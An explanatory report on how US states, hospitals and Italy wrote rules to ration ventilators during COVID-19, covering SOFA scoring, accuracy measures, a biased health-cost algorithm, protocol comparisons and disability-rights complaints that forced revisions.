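# How rules and algorithms rationed ventilators, vaccines and scarce treatments in the COVID-19 pandemic, and what this implies for AI

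## Rationing by rule and the plans in place before March 2020

Triage is sorting patients by priority when staff cannot treat them all at once. An allocation rule makes this sorting a stated procedure that uses facts about people or places to set their priority for a scarce good or their share of it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals and governments wrote such rules for ventilators (machines that breathe for patients whose lungs are failing), vaccine doses, drugs and relief money. The rules included point scores that a doctor could add up on paper, formulas, lotteries and statistical models.

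The expected shortage in the United States was large. In March 2020 Emanuel, Persad and colleagues, in *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*, counted about 62,000 full-featured ventilators in the country, perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 more in the national stockpile, and 68,000 to 85,000 adult intensive care beds. In their moderate scenario, 5% of the population would catch the virus and 960,000 people would need intensive care, though not all at once. Staff were likely to run out before machines did. The respiratory therapists in the country's community hospitals could look after at most 100,000 ventilated patients a day at California's legal ratio of one therapist to four patients.

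### The parts of an allocation rule

Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and four patients who need it. A rule for choosing among them starts with an objective, such as saving the most lives. Nobody can know in advance who will survive, so the people writing the rule choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the objective, perhaps how badly each patient's organs are failing. A score converts the proxy into a number or a band, and a cut-off converts the score into a decision. With a single ventilator, the cut-off falls wherever the supply runs out. If two patients have the same score, a tie-breaker separates them, perhaps by age or by lot. The treating doctor, or a committee with no part in the patient's care, may have the power to override the result.

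A rule that sorts everyone into three or four bands produces ties constantly, so the tie-breaker decides most of the close cases.

Choosing an objective is a moral decision that no amount of data can settle. Once planners have chosen one, they can use patient records to check whether a proxy tracks it.

### Objectives that disagree

In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) sorted eight simple principles into four families: treating people equally, favouring the worst off, maximising total benefit, and promoting or rewarding social usefulness. They argued that none of the eight is sufficient alone.

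An example with two invented patients shows why. Both will die without the one available ventilator. The first, a respiratory therapist aged 64, has a 70% chance of surviving on it and would then live about 10 more years. The second, a shop worker aged 30, has a 50% chance of surviving on it and would then live about 50 more years.

| Objective | Comparison | Who gets the ventilator |
|---|---|---|
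| Save the most lives | 0.7 expected survivors against 0.5 | The therapist |
| Save the most life-years | 0.7 × 10 = 7 years against 0.5 × 50 = 25 | The shop worker |
| Give equal chances | None: toss a coin | Either |
| Put the worst off first | Who is sicker, or who has lived less | The shop worker |
| Keep services running | Who can help other patients after recovery | The therapist |

Several rows can be read in more than one way. "Worst off" can mean sickest or youngest. Here the sicker patient is also the younger one, but that would change if the sicker patient were 80. Equal treatment can mean a lottery or first come, first served. Emanuel and colleagues reject the queue because it favours people who live near a hospital and shuts out those who fall ill late, possibly because they followed public health advice. Persad and colleagues had already rejected waiting lists. They also rejected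 "sickest first", arguing that it ignores prognosis. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* recounts both arguments and notes that other ethicists dispute them. The therapist's claim in the last row is also doubtful, since a person sick enough to need a ventilator may not return to work in time to help. Emanuel and colleagues concede this but would still give health workers priority, because these workers took on risk to save others and because the promise of priority may keep them from staying home.

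Saving the most lives has the widest support. *Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* traces that support to philosophers of different schools. Derek Parfit held that we save the larger number because each person counts equally: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Frances Kamm, who is not a utilitarian, observed that tossing a coin between one person and any number of others would treat the choice as if it were one against one. Both arguments are about saving one life or several, so they apply less directly to the therapist and the shop worker, since the ventilator can save only one of them. The therapist's better odds save more lives only when a hospital applies the rule many times. Over 100 such pairs, about 20 more people survive.

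Emanuel and colleagues deal with the conflict by ranking the values. Maximising benefit comes first, and within it the number of people who survive with a reasonable life expectancy comes before the length of their lives. Length matters only between patients whose chances of survival are similar, and a lottery decides between patients with similar prognoses. Under this ranking the therapist gets the ventilator, unless the committee regards 70% and 50% as similar, in which case the shop worker does, so the result depends heavily on how wide a gap counts as similar. In her reply, *Pandemic Justice*, the bioethicist Rosamond Rhodes went further and argued that the four values are inconsistent with one another. The table supports her to the extent that no rule can satisfy every row. Ranking the values leaves that conflict in place, but it makes explicit which patients lose out.

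### The SOFA score

Most American ventilator rules used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, as their proxy. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) examined 26 state guidelines and found that 15 recommended SOFA and three more recommended a modified version. Staff grade each of six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (worst) and add the grades, for a total between 0 and 24.

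| Organ system | What staff measure | 0 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen pressure in arterial blood, divided by the oxygen fraction in inhaled air (mmHg) | Above 400 | 100 or less, with breathing support |
| Clotting | Platelets (thousands per mm³) | Above 150 | 20 or less |
| Liver | Bilirubin (mg/dL) | Below 1.2 | Above 12 |
| Circulation | Blood pressure, and drugs that support it | No low pressure | High doses of such drugs |
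| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness with a maximum of 15 | 15 | Below 6 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine (mg/dL) or urine output | Below 1.2 | Above 5, or under 200 ml of urine a day |

A patient would score 8 on the SOFA scale with an oxygen ratio of 150 on breathing support (3 points), a platelet count of 120 (1), normal bilirubin (0), slightly low blood pressure without drugs to raise it (1), a coma score of 14 (1) and creatinine of 2.5 (2).

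A working group of the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine devised the SOFA score at a conference in Versailles in 1994 and published it in 1996. According to Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues (2023), in *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, the group meant the score to describe how well organs were working, not to predict outcomes, so it attached no equation for the risk of death, which other scores already estimated. The group accepted that any measure of organ failure would correlate with mortality, and Lambden, Laterre and colleagues (2019), in *The SOFA score*, report that a study in 16 countries later found an association between the total score and survival.

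Using SOFA as a proxy for survival therefore had some basis, but it was a second use, and some features that do little harm in a daily chart matter more at a cut-off. *Describing organ dysfunction in the intensive care unit* points out that SOFA's points came from expert consensus, whereas some rival scores used statistical modelling. A point for the liver therefore counts the same as a point for the lungs, whether or not it carries the same danger. The score also doesn't separate old damage from new, so a patient with long-standing kidney disease can have kidney points before catching any infection. Lambden and colleagues note that the brain component is the least accurately measured, because staff often have to assume what a sedated patient's coma score would be. Under the original convention, a missing test counts as normal.

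SOFA went from describing patients' illness to rationing their care before COVID-19. *Decision Model for Allocation of Intensive Care Unit Beds* outlines a protocol that Christian and colleagues, worried about avian influenza, proposed for rationing intensive care in a flu pandemic. The protocol used SOFA and had four parts: inclusion criteria, exclusion criteria, minimum qualifications for survival, and a tool that gave priority to the eligible patients most likely to survive.

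### Two ways to measure accuracy

Researchers who check a score against records usually report its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor. Suppose two patients died, with scores of 10 and 6, and three survived, with scores of 8, 5 and 3. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. The 10 exceeds all three survivors' scores and the 6 exceeds two, so the score orders five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. A tie counts as half a correct pair. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly gives 1.

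*Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* reports that the original SOFA reached 0.77 across several large intensive care databases, against 0.79 for a revision proposed in 2025. At 0.77, SOFA misranks the equivalent of 23 pairs in every 100. In March 2020 it was unclear how well it would do among COVID-19 patients, many of whose main problem was in the lungs.

Calibration is a different property. A model is well calibrated if patients die at the rate it predicts, both overall and within each group. If a model assigns 100 patients a 20% risk of death and 20 of them die, it is perfectly calibrated overall. But suppose 5 of the 50 patients from one group died, and 15 of the 50 from another. The true rates were then 10% and 30%. A hospital that refused ventilators to anyone with a predicted risk above 15% would turn away the first group even though its actual death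 rate was 10%.

A model can do well on either AUROC or calibration and badly on the other. If every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model were halved, the order of patients and therefore the AUROC would not change, but the model's calibration would be poor.

### A proxy that misled

The usefulness of a well-calibrated score also depends on what it predicts. The best-known demonstration is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science* a few months before the pandemic. The paper examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients with complex illnesses for a programme offering dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this class to roughly 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients with risk scores at or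 above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the hospital referred those above the 55th to their own doctor, who could consider enrolling them.

The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers trained it to predict the next year's medical spending. Its spending predictions were well calibrated. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, with 4.8 active chronic conditions against 3.8 at the 97th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. The developers had left race out of the inputs, but this did not prevent the disparity.

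To gauge the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a correction. At the automatic cut-off, they replaced healthier White patients just above the line with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is often quoted, but none of the models the team trained came near it. The researchers trained these models on the hospital's own data and took the top 3% of scores from each. The selected group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted active chronic conditions, so changing the target alone almost doubled the Black share.

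The doctors' power to override helped very little. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the highest predicted illness within the same score bands would have given 26.9%. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new prediction target that combined health with cost. This cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score from 48,772 to 7,758.

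### Written rules and learned models

The spending algorithm was a learned model. Its developers chose a target, and a computer used past insurance claims to work out how much each input should count. Most pandemic rules were an older kind, in which a committee sets the inputs, points and cut-offs, as the Versailles group did for SOFA. The main exception is England's QCovid risk model, which researchers fitted to patient records.

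Anyone can read a written rule and object to a line of it before a hospital uses it, but its points may correspond poorly to real risks because nobody estimated them. A learned model may predict its target very well and still have the wrong target, and outsiders can seldom check. Obermeyer and colleagues stress how rare it was to have access to an algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective together. People choose the objective and the proxy for both rules and models, so a committee that uses organ failure as a proxy for the chance of survival can make the same kind of mistake as a company that uses spending as a proxy for illness.

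### How ready the states were

Many of the plans American officials had in early 2020 were written for influenza. The National Academies' *Framework for Equitable Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) recounts how vaccine planning went wrong in the 2009 flu pandemic. Manufacturers delivered late, and the first doses did not cover even the priority groups. The federal government divided supplies among states by population, regardless of how much disease each state had, and some local authorities then dropped the priority groups and gave out vaccine first come, first served. A later federal plan sorted the population into five tiers for a severe flu pandemic and placed adults over 65 in the fourth. That order suited COVID-19 badly, because in early data more than 14% of patients over 80 died.

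In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body, wrote guidance on crisis standards of care, the official rules that let hospitals depart from normal care and ration when demand exceeds supply. Its committee called for ethical grounding, engagement with the public and care providers, legal assurances, clear triggers with lines of responsibility, and clinical decisions that follow evidence-based scoring systems. *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic* (Romney, Fox and colleagues, 2020) checked state documents against that list and found 31 crisis plans, 18 of them specific to pandemic influenza. Only 16 had clear triggers and lines of responsibility, so hospitals covered by the rest could not be sure when rationing would start or on whose authority.

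Piscitello and colleagues reached a lower count, 26 states, because they left out drafts and plans without specific advice on ventilators. Even that count overstates how prepared states were in March, since it runs to 10 May 2020 and some states wrote or revised their rules that spring. Colorado's plan, for example, was dated 5 April, according to the state-by-state table in *No protocol and no liability*. Alabama entered the pandemic with a document from 2010, and Arkansas had no official guidelines.

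Fifteen of the 26 guidelines gave the decision to a triage committee independent of patient care, while the other 11 did not discuss who should decide. No guideline set out how the state would check on its use, and none reported validating its scoring against patient data, although 11 years earlier the Institute of Medicine had asked for evidence-based scores. The states also disagreed about which factors to count. A patient with a SOFA score of 6 and a condition likely to be fatal within a year would have had intermediate priority for a ventilator in Pennsylvania and high priority in New York.

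## How the ventilator protocols of spring 2020 ranked patients

Pennsylvania and New York would have treated the same patient differently because the people who wrote their rules had different aims. Some states relied on panels that had spent years on the problem, while others convened a committee in March and published rules within weeks. Hospitals adapted whatever protocols they could find, including proposals just published in medical journals.

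### Who wrote the protocols

New York had one of the oldest rules in the country, the *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) of the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law, a state panel of doctors, lawyers, ethicists and clergy. The Task Force released a draft for influenza in 2007 and spent eight more years revising it with a clinical workgroup and 13 focus groups. *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (Han and Koch, 2020) explains that the revision was meant to reflect the public's values and rest on clinical evidence. The Task Force conceded that nobody had tried the protocol in a real shortage.

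Maryland's framework for rationing scarce treatment began with 15 forums that Daugherty-Biddison, Gwon and colleagues held with 324 residents and health professionals between 2012 and 2014 (*Maryland Framework for the Allocation of Scarce Life-sustaining Medical Resources*, 2017). Participants discussed six principles, including a lottery, short-term survival, long-term survival and priority for the young, and most were reluctant to rely on any single one. The framework combined saving the most lives with saving the most life-years. According to *Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* (2022), five hospital systems, including Johns Hopkins, turned it into a usable rule early in the pandemic.

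Massachusetts had far less time to write its guidance. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Crisis Standards of Care Planning Guidance for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) came out on 7 April, four weeks after the governor declared an emergency. Its 16 authors were mostly hospital doctors and ethicists, along with a hospital lawyer and a minister who ran a hospital chaplaincy. None of them represented patients or disabled people.

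The committee could work from an existing framework, which the intensive care physician Douglas White and the bioethicist Bernard Lo had published in the medical journal *JAMA* in late March. It added points for organ failure to points for life-limiting illness, excluded no category of patient outright and used age to break ties. WBUR (2020), a Boston public radio station, noted that the Massachusetts guidance followed it closely, and Pennsylvania's had the same design. Emanuel and colleagues' paper, published a few days earlier, was at least as prominent, but it ranked values and assigned no points, whereas a hospital that needed a protocol quickly could copy White and Lo's table almost unchanged.

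Hospitals also wrote their own versions. Catholic Health's *Considerations for Allocating Medical Resources during Covid-19* (2020), written for a hospital group in Buffalo, adapted New York's rule. The document was marked on its cover page as reserved for medical staff and "Not for Public Distribution".

### How far the states differed

Piscitello and colleagues could review only documents that states had made public, so their count of 26 excludes private hospital documents of this kind. The 26 used six different scoring systems for adults and eight ways of breaking a tie. Six states used age as the first tiebreaker, and five allowed order of arrival to decide. Twenty-two discussed taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, though few explained how to tell the family. Only half reported involving the community in writing the rules, and none cited a law requiring hospitals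 to follow them.

States differed most over whether to exclude some patients before scoring them. Eleven states did so, for conditions that in some states included metastatic cancer, severe dementia and end-stage organ disease. Colorado, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania advised against it. Piscitello and colleagues point to patients on dialysis, who can live for years and may be eligible for a transplant. A state that excluded them would have passed over some people who were more likely to survive the infection than the patients it treated.

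To show what such differences would mean in practice, *Winning the Lottery* (Sohmer, Fridman and colleagues, 2025) applied six American protocols from the start of the pandemic to nine invented patients who needed three available ventilators. A 45-year-old nurse with a SOFA score of 14 received one only under California's rule, because of her occupation. The protocols do disagree, but the paper overstates how much. In its results, a Pittsburgh protocol and a Florida one chose the same three patients, although the paper reports that no two protocols made the same allocation. It also broke ties under New York's protocol by order of arrival, when the protocol calls for a lottery. Four of the nine patients would have entered that lottery for the three ventilators.

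### New York: exclusions, colours and a lottery

New York's protocol has three steps. The first excludes patients with conditions that kill immediately or almost immediately even with aggressive treatment. The list covers certain cardiac arrests, low blood pressure that no treatment can reverse, brain injuries that leave no response to pain, burns with a predicted survival of 10% or less, and any other condition that would be fatal as quickly. It does not include cancer, dementia or kidney failure.

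The second step sorts the remaining patients by SOFA score. Patients scoring up to 7, or with a single failing organ, get a red code and the highest priority. Those scoring 8 to 11 are yellow and get a ventilator only once every red patient has one. Excluded patients and those scoring 12 or more are blue. They receive other treatment or palliative care unless ventilators become plentiful again. Patients who can manage without a ventilator are green.

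The protocol forbids ranking patients within a colour. The Task Force reasoned that a score of 5 does not indicate a meaningfully lower risk than a score of 6, so a lottery decides who gets each ventilator that comes free. The one exception is that a patient aged 17 or under may go before adults with equivalent prospects. Adults draw lots with each other whatever their age.

The lottery would often decide who got a ventilator. In the University of Rochester's hospitals, 86% of ventilated patients had scores of 1 to 7 when doctors first put them on a ventilator, according to Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation*.

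The third step, reassessment, decides whether a patient keeps the ventilator.

### Massachusetts: points for organ failure and for life expectancy

Massachusetts converts a patient's SOFA score into 1 to 4 points, adds points for a limited life expectancy, and gives the highest priority to patients with the lowest totals. The state issued a revised version, which is better known, on 20 April after complaints from disability and civil rights advocates. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) describes how six Boston-area hospitals applied the revised scoring. It adds 2 points if the doctor expects the patient to die within five years from an existing condition, and 4 if the doctor expects death within a year. Patients with totals of 1 or 2 are in the highest priority group, those with 3 to 5 in the intermediate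 group, and those with 6 to 8 in the lowest.

The version of 7 April used the same SOFA bands but grouped patients by scores of 1 to 3, 4 to 5 and 6 to 8. It gave the 2 points for major illnesses with a "substantial impact on long-term survival", without specifying a number of years. It also subtracted 2 points for a pregnancy far enough along for the baby to survive, and gave "heightened priority", without a figure, to people doing work vital to the response.

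Hospital leaders and the triage team would decide at least twice a day how many groups the hospital could treat. Within a group, the raw score set the order. Ties went to the patient in the younger age band, and a lottery settled any that remained. The bands seem to have been written in haste, since a patient aged exactly 65 belongs to two of them.

### Maryland: wider bands and a shorter horizon

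The Maryland hospitals' rule also adds two sets of points, but its lowest SOFA band goes up to 8, while the Massachusetts band stops at 5. It adds 3 points for a severe condition likely to cause death within a year and none for a condition likely to cause death later. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating crisis triage*, list the conditions that counted as severe, including metastatic cancer, the most advanced class of heart failure and lung disease past set thresholds. The hospitals also excluded a few patients outright, such as those with some kinds of cardiac arrest or an advanced and irreversible neurological condition.

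### Two patients under three rules

Suppose two adults need the same ventilator. Patient A has a SOFA score of 9, with damage spread over several organs, and no other illness. Patient B has a SOFA score of 5 and a condition that will probably be fatal within five years, but not within one. Neither patient meets any exclusion criterion.

| | New York, 2015 | Massachusetts, revised April 2020 | Maryland hospitals, 2021 version |
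|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA bands | Up to 7 red; 8–11 yellow; 12 and over blue | Below 6: 1 point; 6–9: 2; 10–12: 3; above 12: 4 | Up to 8: 1 point; 9–11: 2; 12–14: 3; above 14: 4 |
| Limited life expectancy | No effect | 2 points if death is likely within five years; 4 if within one | 3 points if death is likely within one year |
| Patient A | Yellow | 2 + 0 = 2, highest group | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Patient B | Red | 1 + 2 = 3, intermediate group | 1 + 0 = 1 |
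| Who goes first | B | A | B |

B is less acutely ill under all three rules. If Massachusetts dropped its life-expectancy points, B would rank first, with 1 point to A's 2. B would also rank first if Massachusetts kept those points but adopted Maryland's one-year limit. If Massachusetts instead adopted Maryland's SOFA bands, A would stay ahead. The reversal therefore comes from a single value judgement about whether a patient's likely death some years after leaving hospital should count against that patient now.

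New York disregards B's long-term prognosis because its Task Force defined survival as surviving the current episode of illness. The Massachusetts committee wrote in its first version that the aim was to maximise the number of life-years saved. Maryland's rule falls in between. If B's condition were likely to be fatal within one year, B would have 4 points in Maryland and A would go first there too, but New York would still choose B.

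In the Rochester records, 76% of ventilated patients with SOFA scores of 1 to 7 survived to leave hospital, compared with 56% of those with scores of 8 to 11. These rates allow a rough comparison of A and B. Suppose B, who has the lower score, would live 4 more years after recovery and A would live 20. Choosing B saves more lives on average (0.76 against 0.56), but choosing A saves more life-years (about 11 against 3).

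The size of the penalty is also a judgement. In Massachusetts, an expected death within five years adds as many points as moving up two SOFA bands, so B ranks level with an otherwise healthy patient whose SOFA score is 10, 11 or 12. The guidance of 7 April gives no calculation to support the figure. If the penalty were 1 point, A and B would tie.

Small differences in measurement can matter as much as the values behind a protocol. One more point for organ failure would raise A's SOFA score to 10, which converts to 3 points in Massachusetts and puts A level with B. Under the 7 April version, the outcome could also depend on the hospital. Both patients would have been in the top group, where A ranked ahead on raw score. But the protocol let each hospital define a tie as two patients in the same group, and a hospital that did so would have given the ventilator to whichever patient was in the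 younger age band.

The Massachusetts rule is also a crude way to count life-years. Otherwise healthy patients aged 30 and 75 both get 0 points for life expectancy, although the younger can expect to live decades longer. The points depend only on whether death is likely within one year or five. The revised guidance calls this "near-term prognosis", but New York's Task Force would probably not have accepted that label for a period of five years.

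### Keeping the ventilator

Front-end triage is deciding who gets a ventilator, and back-end triage is deciding later whether that patient keeps it. Without back-end triage, a hospital whose ventilators were all in use would have none to offer the next patient, however good that person's chances. Emanuel and colleagues argued that withdrawing a ventilator to save others is justifiable and that hospitals should warn patients of the possibility on admission.

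Under New York's protocol, staff reassess patients after 48 hours, after 120 hours and every 48 hours after that, comparing each new SOFA score with the last. Patient A would have started with a score of 9 if a ventilator had been free. If the score were still 9 at 48 hours, the protocol's chart would put A in the blue group, the first to lose their ventilators. A drop to 8 would put A in the red group, although the accompanying text specifies "significant improvement".

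Patient B could lose the ventilator without getting any worse, because a score that stays at 5 is rated yellow at 48 hours but blue at 120 hours. Once rated blue, B would keep the ventilator unless a red patient was waiting. In that case, a lottery among all the blue patients on ventilators would decide who lost one. If every ventilated patient is red, nobody loses a ventilator, even if another red patient is waiting.

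The Task Force designed this timetable for influenza. Riviello and colleagues found that ventilated patients in their six hospitals, with and without COVID-19, spent a median of 10 days on a ventilator, so the 120-hour test would have come about halfway through the median time on a ventilator. Colorado allowed withdrawal only after 14 to 21 days. Massachusetts suggested a first review at 72 hours but told hospitals to fit the length of the trial to the disease. It used clinical judgement as well as SOFA to decide whether a patient was declining or failing to progress.

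Withdrawing ventilators troubled participants in Maryland's forums more than most other parts of the plan. Lay participants objected most to taking a ventilator from someone who was not deteriorating, which is B's situation on the fifth day. Daugherty-Biddison and colleagues recommended that hospitals be cautious about withdrawal but kept it as an option.

### Triage officers and appeals

Both New York and Massachusetts assigned the job of acting on these scores to someone other than the treating doctor. In New York, the attending physician examines the patient and sends the results to a triage officer or committee, who assigns the colour without meeting the patient. In Massachusetts, the triage officer is a senior doctor experienced in critical care, supported by at least a nurse and an administrator, and should finish the first assessment within 90 minutes. The separation is meant to make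 decisions more objective, and it also spares doctors from choosing between their own patient and a stranger.

Massachusetts even planned the conversation with the family. By default, the treating doctor would explain how ill the patient was, and the triage officer would explain the decision and make clear that the treating doctor had not made it.

Families had little room to challenge the outcome. If a patient in Massachusetts was denied a ventilator, the only ground for appeal was an error in the score, and the triage team that had produced the score would recalculate it. A decision to withdraw a ventilator could go to a review committee, where three members could decide by majority vote, by telephone if necessary, with no further appeal. Members came from a list that included the chief medical officer, chief nurse and lawyer of the hospital whose decision was being challenged. Nobody could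 appeal on the ground that the rule itself was wrong. Patients whom paramedics or emergency staff had put on a ventilator before triage had no right to a committee review if their score then turned out too high to keep it.

New York's Task Force similarly recommended that individual appeals cover only procedural faults, such as a decision that overlooked a relevant clinical fact, and that all cases be reviewed periodically afterwards for wider problems. These limits on appeals are practical, because no other patient can use a ventilator while it is held back for an appeal. They also meant that people could object to a cut-off only before or after the emergency.

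### Italy and the question of age

Italian hospitals ran short before American ones, and their doctors had no points table. On 6 March 2020 SIAARTI, the national society of anaesthetists and intensive care specialists, published ethical recommendations. It warned that hospitals might eventually need an age limit for admission to intensive care, to keep beds for patients with a better chance of survival and more years of life ahead, but it did not specify an age. It told doctors to consider other illnesses and general fitness too, and rejected first come, first served.

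The guidance was more open about age than most American rules but much less exact. It gives no definite answer for patients A and B, because the result would depend on their ages and the treating team's view of everything else. A later Italian document, from January 2021, said doctors should consider age as part of an overall assessment rather than apply a preset cut-off.

New York's Task Force had rejected old age as a criterion on the grounds that it discriminates and that age already affects any measure of overall health. The second claim is empirical, and in March 2020 nobody could check it for COVID-19. Other rules fell between the Italian and New York positions. Massachusetts used age to break ties, while Utah made it part of the ranking itself. A Canadian protocol that Walsh and colleagues examined put frail patients aged 80 and over in the lowest category.

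### Rules or bedside judgement

Italy's approach left much of the decision to the doctors on the ward. New York's Task Force rejected relying on clinical judgement alone as too subjective to serve the goal of saving the most lives. Many people in Maryland's forums feared that doctors would make biased choices. Health professionals in the forums knew the weaknesses of scoring tools but still looked for ways to adapt them, and Daugherty-Biddison and colleagues concluded that any clinical assessment should use objective data where possible. A shared rule also makes a patient's chances depend less on which hospital treats them.

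The main objection is that an error in a rule affects everyone the rule ranks. One doctor's misjudgement affects that doctor's patients, and another doctor may err in the opposite direction. But if a statewide score overstates the danger to some group, it ranks every member of that group too low in every hospital. Walsh and colleagues note that points for existing illness may disadvantage people with chronic conditions, widen racial and economic disparities, and waste ventilators if the predictions are unreliable. Patients with chronic kidney disease could be penalised twice, because the disease already raises their SOFA score and would also add points as an existing illness.

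This is a strong argument against using an untested score, and no state had reported testing its own. It is a weaker argument for returning to bedside judgement, because doctors who share a prejudice will also err in the same direction, and without a stated rule their errors are hard to detect.

The Massachusetts rule set the number of points for a poor prognosis but still relied on bedside judgement for the prognosis itself. The hospitals that Riviello and colleagues studied asked each attending physician whether, in their "best clinical judgment", the patient was likely to survive more than five years. The answer supplies the 2 points that put A ahead of B. A more optimistic answer from B's doctor would have reversed the order, even though the system of triage officers was supposed to keep treating doctors out of the decision.

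Outsiders could object to a rule if it was published. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health revised its guidance 13 days after publishing it, in response to comments from hospitals and from people who expected it to put them at a disadvantage. Families in Buffalo had no such opportunity because the protocol there was marked for medical staff only.

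## Disability complaints and court rulings on triage rules, 2020 to 2025

In 2020, disability organisations objected to the rationing rules of many US states, including Massachusetts. They saw faults in the wording of the rules, so they could complain without waiting for a hospital to refuse someone a ventilator. They took their complaints to the Office for Civil Rights (OCR), the branch of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that enforces civil rights law against organisations receiving the department's money. In Germany, nine people with disabilities went to the Federal Constitutional Court. The German dispute lasted five years and eventually became about who has the power to write a triage rule.

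### Complaints to the Office for Civil Rights

Advocates filed a complaint against Washington State on 23 March 2020 and another against Alabama the next day, according to *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program* in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a legal database. On 28 March the Office for Civil Rights (OCR) at the US Department of Health and Human Services issued guidance that disability discrimination was illegal and that hospitals could not give disabled or older people the lowest priority for care.

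Alabama had the crudest rule, a 2010 annex to its emergency plan that, according to the complaint, allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or "moderate to severe dementia". The annex also appeared to allow exclusion by age. People given the first label have very different chances of surviving pneumonia, so the clause was poorly suited even to saving the most lives. Alabama had released new guidelines on 28 February, but HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020) notes that the old criteria were still on state web pages and that it was unclear whether they still applied. Within 15 days of the complaint, the state had taken them down, declared publicly that they were not in effect, and promised not to single out disabilities or set age cut-offs in future.

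Pennsylvania's rule gave lower priority to patients with certain conditions but excluded nobody outright. The conditions included dementia and cancers with an expected survival of under ten years, according to the table in *No protocol and no liability*. Disability Rights Pennsylvania and other groups complained on 3 April that the state was scoring patients by diagnosis instead of assessing them individually. On 16 April, HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020) announced that the state had removed the automatic penalties for particular disabilities and now required individual assessments based on objective medical evidence.

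Tennessee's plan would have disqualified people with advanced neuromuscular disease, metastatic cancer, traumatic brain injury or dementia, according to the complaint against it. The neuromuscular clause applied to patients "requiring assistance with activities of daily living or requiring chronic ventilator support". *No protocol and no liability* found the same phrase in the rules of Louisiana, Utah and north Texas, so the states had evidently copied it from one another or from a common source. The clause was a mistake because needing help with tasks such as dressing does little to predict whether a person who has lived that way for years will survive an infection.

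These faults came to light only when a shortage looked likely and advocacy groups with lawyers read the published plans line by line. Alabama's criteria were by then ten years old. In Tennessee, Governor Bill Lee's administration had inherited the state's document, was surprised by it and said it had no intention of using it, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Tennessee reaches medical care pact*.

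### What the settlements removed

OCR's early settlements dealt with named diagnoses and age limits. It demanded much more in the Tennessee agreement of 26 June (HHS, *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans*, 2020), and more again in the Utah agreement of 20 August (HHS, *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care*, 2020).

| Change announced | Alabama, 8 April | Pennsylvania, 16 April | Tennessee, 26 June | Utah, 20 August |
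|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusion or automatic penalty for named disabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No age cut-offs | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| No use of long-term life expectancy | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| No penalty for needing more resources or more time | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Survival score adjusted for existing disability | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Patients keep ventilators they bring from home | – | – | Yes | Yes |
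| No pressure on patients to forgo treatment | – | – | – | Yes |

SOFA's brain score provides an example of the fifth row. It depends on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which gives up to 5 of its 15 points for speech. A fully alert patient who has never been able to speak gets only 1 point for speech, for a total of 11, which SOFA converts into 2 points for brain failure. If the patient's other organs add 6 points, the SOFA total is 8 when it should be 6. In New York, that could move the patient from the red group to the lower-priority yellow one because of a lifelong disability unrelated to the infection. Tennessee and Utah told hospitals to make "reasonable modifications" in such cases so that the score would reflect the actual risk of death.

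New York also faced a complaint, in which Disability Rights New York argued that the state's 2015 guidelines did not explicitly bar hospitals from considering disability. Hospitals would therefore tend, it argued, to class disabled people as having disqualifying conditions even when those conditions did not affect short-term survival. Advocates also objected to giving chronically disabled patients the same clinical tests as everyone else, such as checking how well they manage when staff remove the breathing tube.

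Correcting the coma score makes a prediction more accurate, but dropping the penalty for resource use can conflict with saving the most lives. OCR first addressed that penalty in Tennessee, according to the Autistic Self Advocacy Network (2020). Over 20 days, one ventilator can serve one patient who needs it for 20 days, or two patients who need it for 10 days each, one after the other. If the second patient can wait and all three are equally likely to recover, a rule that ignores duration may save one person where it could have saved two. OCR was concerned that patients who need longer treatment because of age or disability would automatically go to the back of the queue.

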